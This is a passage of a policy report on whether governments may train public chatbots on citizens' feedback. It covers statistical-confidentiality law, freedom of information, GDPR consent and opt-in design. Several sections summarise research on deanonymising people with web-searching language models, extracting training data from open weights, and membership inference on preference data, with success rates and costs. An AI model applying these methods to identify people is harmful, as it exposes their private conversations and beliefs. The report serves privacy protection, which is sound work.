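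A workable rule is to restrict the use of individual records but let officials act on the statistics drawn from them. Census counts, for example, determine how many seats each US state has in the House of Representatives, but no official may use a household's form to decide anything about that household. CIPSEA restricts disclosure only when the data are in identifiable form. Once a statistical agency has published an error rate, any official may act on it.

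Chatbot techniques fall on different sides of this line. Finding that 14% of answers about foreign work periods are wrong is plainly statistical. A reward model might also count as a statistical result, if a statistical agency trained it and could show that nobody can use it to identify a respondent. The chatbot's developers could then use it to score responses to prompts from other sources, without receiving the citizens' conversations. Direct preference optimization produces no separate reward model, so the citizens' records directly change the model that serves the public. Training on users' follow-up messages has the same problem. A chatbot that remembers the widow's earlier questions when it answers her next one is using her data to serve her, which is an operational use.

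On this reading, CIPSEA leaves some room for training a reward model and very little for training the chatbot itself. The EU definition makes even the reward model doubtful, and probably rules it out for a body that is not a statistical authority. A legislature could settle the matter by defining a permitted training use, but this would create an exception to statistical confidentiality, which agencies would have to disclose in their pledge.

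### Laws that can open the records

Other public-sector laws exist to make government records available, and a chatbot log is a government record. In January 2025, *New Scientist* asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The department refused in its *Response* (2025) of February 11. The history would have included both personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). A new request, also on February 11, was limited to prompts and responses from Kyle's work as minister, and the department released them on March 11. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and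 podcasts*.

The case shows that a department can hold chatbot prompts and responses as information that the public may request. Freedom-of-information law generally exempts private individuals' personal data, so the case does not show that anyone could obtain the widow's conversation. But staff who receive a request for a sample of a public chatbot's logs would have to decide which details identify someone, and they could misjudge an indirect clue such as nine years in Norway. Officials' prompts are not released automatically either. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that it held AI prompts from other ministers but withheld them. Irish lawyers quoted by the Law Society of Ireland say their country's law could also cover officials' use of such tools.

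Statistical law blocks freedom-of-information requests for the data, at least while the statisticians keep it. CIPSEA treats release under the US Freedom of Information Act as a nonstatistical purpose, which its pledge rules out. In Britain, section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* blocks such requests, but under section 40 the bar no longer applies once another public authority has received the information and holds it for its own purposes. If British statisticians returned a batch of flagged conversations to the chatbot's developers, the conversations would lose that protection and depend on the general exemption for personal data.

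An operator can avoid requests for chat records by keeping none. *New Scientist* reported that British departments do not retain the prompts that civil servants type into Redbox, an internal government chatbot. According to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), the data protection specialist Jon Baines called the government's inability to retrieve them surprising. An operator that keeps no records also loses the data on its chatbot's failures, and it may conflict with archives law. US agencies, for example, may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, so an operator cannot set its own retention period. The National Archives opens even individual US census returns after 72 years, and it released those from 1950 in April 2022.

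Courts can demand records too. In 1961 the US Supreme Court held that the government could require a company to hand over the copy it had kept of a census report, even though the Census Bureau's copy was confidential. Congress responded in 1962 by making such copies immune from legal process, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Information as confidential; exception* (2024). The conversation history on a chatbot user's phone is a similar copy. A statistical pledge that covered only the operator's database would leave that history open to a court order or a police search.

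A chatbot operator has to watch for attackers who flood the service or try to extract other people's data, and this monitoring conflicts with a promise to use data only for statistics. American statistical agencies faced a similar conflict after a 2015 law extended the screening of federal networks for cyberattacks, and they rewrote their pledges to tell respondents that the government screens the systems carrying their answers. A chatbot operator could limit the conflict by keeping network addresses in a separate security log and deleting them within days, but it still could not honestly promise to use the data only for statistics.

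### A separate unit for feedback

These conflicts are easier to manage if the operator does not hold the feedback. A government could create a small statistical unit that receives ratings and complaints, analyses them under statistical law, and gives the chatbot's developers only results that do not identify anyone.

The unit could sit inside an existing ministry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024) counts more than 100 agencies, units and programs that do statistical work across the US government. To gain formal status under CIPSEA, a unit needs a designation from the Office of Management and Budget and must do predominantly statistical work. The chatbot's own developers would fail that test because they mainly run a service, but a unit that only studied feedback might pass. The status would help because CIPSEA lets statistical agencies and units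 appoint outside agents, and a small office would probably need contractors who know how to train models.

Collection would need two clearly separate channels. The widow could report a mistake to the pension office, which would use her name and the facts she gave to correct her case. Or she could send the conversation to the unit, which would first tell her that it would use the record only for statistics. The developers would not keep a copy of what she sent to the unit, because a copy would remain open to caseworkers, courts and information requests. The unit could instead ask the operator for existing logs under the rule that gives statisticians access to administrative data. That would give the unit many more examples of failures, but the original logs would stay unprotected until the operator deleted them.

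Inside the unit, sworn analysts would read or process the conversations on isolated machines. CIPSEA's rules for sharing business data between agencies require a record of who has looked at confidential data and for which project, which is a useful precedent. The unit could then release error rates by topic, descriptions of common faults, and test questions with invented facts in place of the originals. American statistical agencies must assess the risk of any confidential dataset before they publish it, and the unit would have to assess a reward model at least as thoroughly before giving it to the developers.

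The arrangement can leave individuals without timely help. Suppose an analyst sees that the chatbot gave the widow a wrong deadline and that she is about to lose money. The analyst could not alert the pension office without the widow's informed consent, because CIPSEA's definition of a nonstatistical purpose covers any use that affects a particular person's benefits, even a helpful one. The unit could report that answers about foreign work periods often give the wrong deadline, and the office could then write to every pensioner with foreign work periods on record. This would be slower and would not help someone in immediate danger, so the live service would have to respond to signs of abuse or suicidal thoughts itself, before any feedback reached the unit.

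A unit inside a ministry is also still subject to the ministry's instructions. Federal rules let American statistical agencies choose the protection methods they judge most effective. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Commerce Department departed from those rules when it banned one group of methods in June 2026. A law establishing a feedback unit could let only the unit's head choose its protection methods and require ministers to publish any instruction about confidentiality.

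## How can feedback expose the people who gave it?

A feedback unit can choose sensible protections only if it knows how its data could expose people. Published totals can do so, as the reconstruction of individual records from the 2010 Census showed. A reader may also recognise who wrote a conversation, or a model may repeat text from its training. An outsider may be able to test whether developers trained on a particular record, or work out someone's opinion from a vote.

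### Conversations without names

Removing names protects people from readers who have nothing but the text. It often fails when readers can search other sources, because a few ordinary details together may fit only one person. A patient investigator could always do this search by hand, but language models with web access can now do it in minutes.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model searched the web for publications matching each description, and Li checked the strongest matches by hand. Six interviews led to specific publications, with each attempt taking about four minutes and costing less than $0.50. Some were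 theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Several scientists had revealed the identifying details gradually, as they answered the interviewer's follow-up questions. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm those identities, so other researchers built tests with known answers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summaries to a model with web search. The model named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and each profile cost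 $1 to $4. The success rate would probably be lower for people who had tried to hide their identity, since these users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how much redaction helps. Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five models best at identifying these people each named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then used standard software to mask the names in a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the sample. Like the GOV.UK Chat filter, the software looks for fixed categories of identifier, so it misses the combinations of details the models relied on, such as a job, a project and a span of years.

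Replacing the revealing details with plausible false ones worked better and cut the models' average accuracy on the sample from 75% to 34%. But developers could not use this method on the widow's complaint without losing the facts they need to check it. Blocking web search is also only a partial remedy, because three of the models still named 15 to 28% of the people in the full set of interviews from what they had learned in training.

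All these people had left a lot of information about themselves online. Success was much rarer with less favourable material. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found verifiable matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a model 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained personal details but no names. They could confirm one identification, of a member of their own group, in which at most 12 people could have written the logs. The same method identified 10 people from 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. Ko and colleagues had chosen histories with more than 200 searches and recurring places, jobs or interests.

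Most pension claimants have less of a public record than a scientist, so a stranger searching the web might well fail to identify the widow. An official with access to her government's pension register would not need the web, because the register probably contains very few men who worked in Norway for nine years and died in a particular month.

An official might identify someone who gave feedback without trying to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them without names, that had exactly one person in common. They asked an ordinary analytical question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 matched the person across the tables anyway in 70 to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Each table had only ten rows, so matching people in a real register would be harder, but an analyst who asked a model to compare anonymous complaints with case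 files could receive names without asking for them.

### Matching people to their own history

An operator that holds identified conversations can also compare them with anonymous ones. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, using real logs from WildChat and from SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' conversations with coding assistants. They treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the operator's identified records. Software converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the attack matched each anonymous conversation to the closest identified one.

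The researchers set the match threshold so that the attack wrongly accepted at most 10% of users with no earlier history. The attack then linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75% of the programmers (a group of only about 30) and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. Rewriting the messages in a uniform style or replacing identifiers with placeholders made little difference.

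The WildChat result is weaker than it looks because, on a service with equal numbers of users with and without a history, the attack would mistake a newcomer for a known user about as often as it identified a known user correctly. An official who acted on a match could easily accuse the wrong person.

The amount of text per person seems to explain much of the gap between the two collections. Users wrote only 45 words in a typical WildChat conversation and 58 in a typical SWE-Chat one, but the programmers in SWE-Chat contributed an average of 27 conversations each, compared with seven for WildChat users. Programmers may also be easier to recognise because they return to the same project.

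Lermen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and had models match the sets. With the threshold set so that 90% of the proposed matches were right, the models correctly matched 3.1% of the users whose two sets had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

This makes long retention risky. GOV.UK Chat keeps up to a year of a person's questions under one code. If the agency deleted the code from only some of them, it might still be able to reconstruct some of the history. compar:IA never links a visitor's sessions, but Pham and colleagues could also group conversations by author much better than chance, without knowing any names. Someone who often visits and writes about the same unusual problem could therefore leave a recognisable series of conversations in the public archive.

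### Text that a model repeats

Deleting the log does not remove what a model learned from it. Training makes the model more likely to produce the examples in its data, sometimes so likely that it reproduces a particular example.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied whether models reproduce the data that developers use late in training to shape their behaviour. At that stage, developers usually introduce a fixed conversation format, with special markers that show where the user's turn begins. When the researchers gave models only these opening markers, the models tended to continue with questions and answers resembling those from the late stages of training.

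The main experiment used OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, so the researchers could check the model's output against that data. They generated a million samples and looked for the closest match to each among 939,000 examples used to train the model to imitate good answers. Comparing meaning revealed at least ten times as much copying as comparing the wording letter by letter, which found almost none. The model once produced a multiple-choice maths problem with the same question, answer and working as a training example but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning but only 0.70 for similarity of wording.

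The tenfold difference matters more to a company protecting valuable training data than to a citizen protecting a secret. A near copy of the maths problem is as useful for training as the original, but a near copy of the widow's message that changed the country and the number of years would not identify her.

Exact copies are more worrying. Barbero and colleagues found that a second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, repeated some of its training questions word for word after learning to solve problems through reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to reproduce the questions. The probability of the model generating some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a millionfold increase. If a state-run service used citizens' questions as prompts in reinforcement learning, the model might retain those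 questions too.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, makes extraction easier. The operator of a hosted chatbot adds the conversation markers itself and can limit the number of requests and watch for suspicious ones. Anyone who downloads the weights controls the whole input, can generate millions of samples unobserved, and can read the exact probability of any text. The publisher cannot recall the copies if a researcher later finds a better attack. Barbero and colleagues note that their method does not directly transfer to closed models, although an attacker might find a way to imitate the markers.

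If Apertus's builders trained it on citizens' complaints and published the weights as usual, they would give outsiders all of these advantages. But a ministry that ran its own version on its own servers would keep the protections of a hosted service.

Barbero and colleagues could check every sample against the real training data, but an outsider could not. If a model trained on confidential data produced a message about a widow and nine years in Norway, the outsider would have to work out whether a citizen had written it or the model had made it up. The researchers also found that models were more likely to reproduce examples that appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training, so a citizen's unusual message might be safer than a common question. But both experiments used data made for teaching skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so they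 cannot show how often a model would repeat private conversations.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether developers trained a model on it. The answer can be sensitive if the dataset has a revealing subject. If a ministry trained a model only on complaints about refused asylum claims, confirming that a conversation was in the data would also confirm what it was about.

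Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack for preference data. It compares the finished model with a reference model, ideally the version from just before preference training. For a question x with preferred response A and rejected response B, the attack calculates:

Score = π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) − π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)

As before, π is the probability under the trained model and π₀ is the probability under the earlier one. If training doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If training changed neither, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. A high score suggests the model trained on this pair. However, a model that has learned a general rule will also favour the better response in pairs it has never seen, so the attack works only when the model fits its training pairs more closely than new ones.

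Researchers usually report an attack's success as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. Feng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on questions from Stack Exchange, where users vote for the best answers. The attack's AUC was 93% after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 52% after reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They attribute the difference to DPO's direct use of the preference pairs.

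The attack's success also depended on how difficult the task was. When the researchers used DPO to train the same model, Mistral, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the attack's AUC was only 56%. Mistral had learned to tell the preferred responses from the others almost at once, so fitting the data required little memorisation of particular pairs.

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) repeated the attack on newer models and on data more like a chatbot's. They used 14,167 English examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. After ordinary DPO, the AUC was 73.5% for Qwen-3-4B, 65.4% for Gemma-2-2B and 70.1% for Llama-3-8B. It fell to about 50 or 51% when they trained the models on synthetic preference data instead.

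If an attack can identify training records with an AUC of 70%, the model leaks information, but the attack may reveal little about any one person. It might, for example, catch 64% of the training records while wrongly flagging 36% of the others. If an attacker tested 10,000 conversations, 100 of which were in the training data, the attack would flag 64 of those and about 3,560 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be training records. An average can also hide a few unusual records that are much easier to detect.

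Feng and colleagues call their attack optimistic because it assumes access that many attackers lack. The attacker needs the exact question, both responses and the vote, and must be able to read probabilities from the trained model and a suitable reference model. Public weights meet the last requirement when a state-run model is built on an open one. The other requirements are harder to meet. Someone who has the widow's whole conversation, perhaps from her phone, already knows her secret and would learn only that the state had trained on it. That could help the widow herself if she had refused permission, although one uncertain score would not prove a breach.

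Feng and colleagues concluded, from theoretical work that relies on simplifying assumptions, that the risk grows as the training set shrinks. This matters for a feedback unit because a new public service might begin with only a few thousand votes. The reassuring 52% for reinforcement learning applies to the finished chatbot, so a unit that gave developers a reward model trained on citizens' votes would have to test that model separately.

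### What a vote can reveal

Sometimes the only private part of feedback is which response a person preferred. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dataset in which people compared two machine-written summaries of a public Reddit post. Each person contributed only their choice. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who knows the question and both responses and wants to learn which one the person preferred. They warn that choices on political or ethical questions may expose someone's beliefs or group membership, and could lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

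A single choice between two chatbot answers can be evidence of a person's views. Suppose a chatbot offers two answers about assisted dying, and answer A is preferred by 80% of people who support assisted dying but only 30% of those who oppose it. If the two groups are equally large, a vote for A raises the probability that the voter is a supporter from 50% to 73%, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3). Five such votes from the same person would raise it above 99% if each were independent evidence. Real votes are less informative, because people also choose answers for being shorter, clearer or more polite.

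A vote on answers to a medical question can reveal something about the voter's health. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal remedy is safe, and one of the two answers warns that it interferes with HIV medicine. An employer or insurer might conclude from a vote for that answer that the person takes the medicine, even though the vote doesn't prove it. Most votes on public services would reveal far less. For example, the widow's preference for the answer that named the right form reveals almost nothing about her beyond what her question had already disclosed.

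Even a bare list of choices can identify the person who made them if an attacker knows some of those choices from another source. Ko and colleagues tested this with film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave GPT-5 two of a viewer's ratings, with the dates and some of the scores slightly altered, and asked it to find that viewer among 1,000. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for an older method designed for this. Few people publish their chatbot votes anywhere else, so a stranger would rarely have anything to compare. The chatbot's operator might, however, and could easily match votes to accounts if a feedback unit released them with their exact times.

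Recovering a single vote from a trained model is much harder. An attacker with the weights could see which of two responses training had made more likely, but that mostly reflects what thousands of voters preferred. No experiment described here recovered a person's vote from a model unless the attacker already had the conversation. The film-rating attack needed only two choices, but the attacker had to know them from elsewhere. Attacks on written text succeeded most often with longer material, such as interviews, forum histories or many conversations by the same programmer.

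A public service could avoid collecting such text by asking citizens to compare answers to questions that its own staff wrote. It would then need to protect only the votes and any record of who cast them. But it would learn nothing about cases its staff didn't think of, such as the widow's.

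## When is a citizen's consent to training use valid?

A census is usually compulsory. In England and Wales, anyone who refuses to complete the form risks a fine of up to £1,000, and in return the law requires statisticians to keep the answers confidential. A chatbot operator usually asks for agreement instead. People can refuse, but those who agree have often accepted everything in the privacy notice, including uses that a statistical agency could never make of a census form.

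European data protection law lists consent as one of six legal bases for using personal data, and an organisation needs only one. A public body can therefore train on conversations without consent if the law gives it another basis. If it asks for consent, it has to offer a real choice and respect the answer.

### The tests for valid consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU and has since amended it.

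Consent is free only if a person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. If the pension office answered the widow's question only after she agreed to training, the GDPR would presume that her consent was not free, because the office can answer her without training on her message. The GDPR also presumes this if an organisation asks for a single yes to several uses that it could reasonably separate. One tick box for the chat and another for training would avoid that problem.

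For consent to be informed, a citizen must know at least who controls their data and what the controller will do with it. European Commission guidance adds that the request must state all the purposes in plain language. A phrase like "to improve our services" would hardly tell citizens that their messages may change a model that answers other people. The guidance also requires an active step, such as ticking an empty box. Silence does not count as consent, and neither does a box that the operator has already ticked.

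Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A festival breaks the rule if customers can agree to marketing with one click but must phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw. Under the notice for GOV.UK Chat's app test, users had to contact the privacy team to withdraw, and clearing the history in the app was not enough. The EDPB would probably object if users had agreed with a tap, although its guidance does not bind Britain.

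Consent given to a public body is open to further doubt. Recital 43, in the GDPR's preamble, treats consent as an unsuitable basis where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as the main example. A widow claiming a pension cannot take her claim to another pension office, and she may fear that refusing consent will count against her.

Consent can still be valid under the recital. In one EDPB example, residents can validly consent to join a town's email list about roadworks because those who decline can read the same news on the town's website. A school may likewise ask pupils for permission to print their photographs if refusing does not affect their education. On this reasoning, the pension office could ask the widow for permission to train if she would receive the same answers either way and her caseworker could not see her choice. The case for valid consent would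 be weaker if the office closed its telephone line and made the chatbot the only practical way to get advice. Pupils whose teacher has told them to use a chatbot would have even less freedom to refuse its terms.

In *Power imbalance*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends assessing power imbalances in writing and reviewing the assessment whenever the product changes. The guidance is for companies that make people choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising, but a chatbot operator could use the same procedure before closing another advice channel.

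### Public task, the usual alternative

Public bodies more often rely on "public task", which covers processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority. The task needs a basis in law, and people must be able to foresee how that law will apply to them, though the GDPR does not require a separate statute for each use of data. A statute that requires a pension office to advise the public clearly covers answering the widow's question, but it is much less clear that she could foresee her question becoming training data.

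The word "necessary" sets another limit. According to 11KBW's local government law blog, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Meta that processing is necessary only if no less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the aim as effectively. GOV.UK Chat became more accurate without any training on users' conversations, which makes it harder to argue that such training is necessary. The argument for studying complaints is stronger, because models fixed many more faults when they could see users' complaints.

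People may object to processing based on public task, and the public body must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Using information about health, religion or political opinion needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A chatbot about illnesses would receive health information every day, so a general power to give advice would not be enough to justify training on its conversations.

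Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 slightly narrowed the public task basis. As amended, *Article 6 Lawfulness of processing* requires the public-interest task to be that "of the controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. A software supplier that wanted the widow's conversation for its own models could not rely on the pension office's task. The Act also created a basis called "recognised legitimate interest" for a list of approved purposes. Public authorities cannot use this basis, or the older "legitimate interests" basis on which many companies rely, when performing their tasks. Most training by a British department must therefore rely on either consent or public task.

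A trial at the UK's Department for Business and Trade shows how easily consent and public task become confused. Its assistant answers questions about exporting. The department's *Privacy notice for testing of the AI assistant* gives public task, under the Trade Act 1974, as the legal basis for both answering questions and testing the service. The department keeps transcripts for 90 days and promises to remove identifying data within 30. It also invites participants to take a voluntary survey. According to the *Privacy notice AI assistant user experience survey*, people who enter the survey are "providing consent", but a later paragraph gives public task as the legal basis for the survey as well.

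A participant who has given legal consent can withdraw it at any time, and the department must then delete the data unless it has another valid reason to keep them. If the department relies on public task instead, the participant can only object. The EDPB considers it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that processing depends on their consent while relying on a different basis. But it accepts that researchers may ask for agreement as an ethical safeguard, which is probably what the department meant. The survey notice is labelled a placeholder, so a later version may be clearer. A sentence such as "taking part is voluntary" would avoid the confusion.

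### The EU's unfinished changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to train AI systems on personal data. The EU's data protection authorities called the article unnecessary because they had already confirmed this in 2024 (PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*). Member states also opposed it in a draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but on October 21 they accepted a version of it, now numbered Article 88bis.

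The change is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, has only settled its negotiating position, which Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

Article 88bis would not give a ministry a new basis for training, because the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. A company that runs a chatbot on a publicly built model could benefit, and so could a commercial supplier if its contract let it use citizens' conversations for its own purposes. Governments would need to decide whether to allow that use when they buy the service.

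Other parts of the text would affect ministries directly. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that safeguards and a right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The campaign group noyb replies in its *AI* that these duties already exist and add no real protection. That is largely true for a ministry that relies on public task as its legal basis, since people can already object to such processing.

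The Council would also allow health data and similar information in training sets only if it remained there incidentally. A developer who found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's responses. The operator of a medical chatbot would struggle to argue that its users' symptoms were incidental.

Under another new article, records without direct identifiers would not count as personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people they describe. This rule might be of limited use to a feedback unit that wants to pass conversations to outside developers. Contractors who process data on the unit's behalf would remain fully bound by the GDPR, according to KIberblick, and language models can now identify some people from text without names.

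An organisation may not need to ask for permission again if it reuses data for scientific research, because the GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the organisation first collected the data. The GDPR's preamble includes technological development in research. The EDPB reads the term more narrowly, as a project that follows the methods and ethical standards of its field. A one-off study of why a chatbot misleads widows might qualify, but routine monthly retraining probably would not. The Omnibus would add a legal definition of research, and Science Europe was still asking for amendments to it in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* on November 27, 2026.

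### Notice and clearance in the United States

American federal law relies mainly on notice. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. When the agency asks people for such information, it must state its legal authority, its main purpose, how it routinely shares the records, whether answering is voluntary and what happens if they don't answer. It must also describe the record system in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. A chatbot log organised by user account would normally fall under the Act, while one that staff could search only by topic might not.

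Under the US Privacy Act, an agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record to outsiders, but one exception allows any published "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. The Act is stricter about records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including political speech. An agency may keep such records only if a statute authorises it, the person permits it, or the records relate to authorised law enforcement. This rule could cover an archive of named citizens' votes on an AI's political answers.

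The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency asks ten or more people identical questions. The agency must usually invite public comment for 60 days, and then for another 30 while the Office of Management and Budget reviews the plan. A standard survey after every chatbot conversation would probably need this approval, unlike the widow's question, which does not answer anything the agency asked. Voluntary customer feedback can go through a faster procedure. Reviewers check whether the questions are useful and worth people's time, so their approval does not mean that anyone has agreed to training.

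### Who takes part

Participation depends heavily on what happens to people who do nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% chose to donate when there was no default. The last figure suggests that the opt-in form missed many willing people. The question was hypothetical, but a national health programme later showed an even larger difference.

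Australia introduced an online health record in 2012 for people who signed up. By mid-2018 about six million had done so, roughly a quarter of the population. The government then announced that it would create a record for everyone who did not opt out by January 31, 2019. About 10% opted out, so coverage rose to about 90%, but we can't tell from that figure how many people knew they had a record.

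Distrust can raise opt-out rates quickly. In 2021 the health service in England intended to collect family doctors' records centrally for planning and research. More than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month, and the government postponed the collection.

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on ordinary consumer conversations, apart from exceptions such as those that users submitted as feedback. It then began showing existing users a window with a large button to accept new terms and, beneath it, a smaller switch that permitted training and was already on. Anthropic would keep conversations for up to five years if users left the switch on, and for 30 days if they turned it off. The announcement came before users had chosen, so it could not include the number who left the switch on. A European ministry could not treat leaving the switch on as consent,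 because it was on by default.

Low participation matters more when people who consent differ from those who do not. They differed greatly in a Canadian stroke registry that required patients' consent. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that only 39% of eligible patients joined in the first phase and 51% in the second. Of those who joined, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. Many of the sickest patients died or left before a nurse could ask them, or were too ill to answer. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records. Participants often differed from non-participants in age, income or health, but the direction of these differences varied between studies, so no standard correction would work.

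The same could happen to a pension chatbot. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 users have worked abroad and receive wrong answers 30% of the time, while the other 9,000 receive them 5% of the time. Those who worked abroad account for 300 of the 750 errors, or 40%. Now suppose that only 5% of them allow training, because their questions are more revealing, while 20% of the others do. The available records would contain 15 errors from people who worked abroad and 90 from everyone else. Developers would see only 14% of errors coming from the first group and might fix something else first.

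### Six ways to ask

The table compares six arrangements by how much choice they give, how many conversations they reach, whom they tend to miss and what they cost. The entries are judgements, based partly on the evidence above.

| Model | Freedom | Coverage | Likely bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | People can only avoid the service or leave out facts | Nearly every conversation | Misses what people no longer dare to ask | Low |
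| Opt-out | Real only for people who notice the setting | Usually most users | Misses distrustful and well-informed users | Low |
| Checkbox opt-in | Good if the service works equally well without it | Often a minority | Favours trusting and interested users | Low |
| Opt-in per conversation | Strong, because people know what they have written | Small | Misses sensitive cases | Moderate; repeated requests annoy users |
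| Data donation | Very strong, because the person starts the process | Very small | Favours motivated users and serious complaints | Moderate; staff must check each donation |
| Recruited and paid panel | Strong, though money may sway poorer people | Only recruited people, often with staged questions | Can match the population's age or region; misses rare real cases | High |

The timing of the request matters as much as the default. At sign-up, the widow does not know that she will later mention her husband's death. If she is asked after the conversation, she can read what she wrote and decide whether a stranger may use it. Consent requested after each conversation is therefore better informed than consent given through a single checkbox, whether at sign-up or, as on compar:IA, on arrival. However, fewer people will respond to these requests.

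Data donation is particularly well suited to collecting examples of failures. The widow could send one conversation about a wrong deadline to a separate feedback unit and keep the rest of her history private. But donated complaints cannot show how common an error is, because people donate when they are annoyed. The operator would need a random sample to measure that, which is easier to justify under the public task basis if staff only count errors and do not train on the text.

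A paid panel can represent the public better than volunteers do. PRISM, the research dataset from which Apertus's builders took some of their prompts, contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 paid participants in 75 countries. But if a judgement takes five minutes and the wage is €12 an hour, each judgement costs €1 in wages. Matching compar:IA's 250,000 votes would therefore cost €250,000, plus recruitment and supervision. A panel would also miss most rare errors, just as a test set does.

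One sensible approach is to use a panel to learn what the public prefers and donations to learn what goes wrong. Neither method requires permission to train on everyone's conversations.

### Taking consent back

If the widow withdraws her consent, the operator must stop using her data and delete it unless another purpose justifies keeping it. The operator may not continue under another legal basis without telling her. Under the EDPB's guidelines, training done before the withdrawal remains lawful. Deleting her log is simple if the operator can find it by an account code.

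Removing the widow's conversation is harder once a model has learned from it. Each training step adjusts a large share of the model's numbers, and each later step starts from the result, so developers cannot find and erase a separate group of numbers that came from her conversation. For this reason, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once training has finished.

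The law is unsettled on whether a trained model contains personal data. In a 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators rejected the idea that it never does. They would decide case by case, based on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model or obtain them by asking it ordinary questions. If that likelihood is more than insignificant, keeping the model may itself count as processing a citizen's data.

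The certain remedy is to retrain the model without her record. This would be extremely expensive for a whole language model, but feedback training comes late and is relatively short, so a developer can save a copy of the model just before that stage and repeat only that stage with the remaining records. Another method, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. With 20 equal parts, retraining after one withdrawal takes only a twentieth of the work. The saving disappears if 200 people withdraw between releases, because every part would almost certainly contain at least one of their records.

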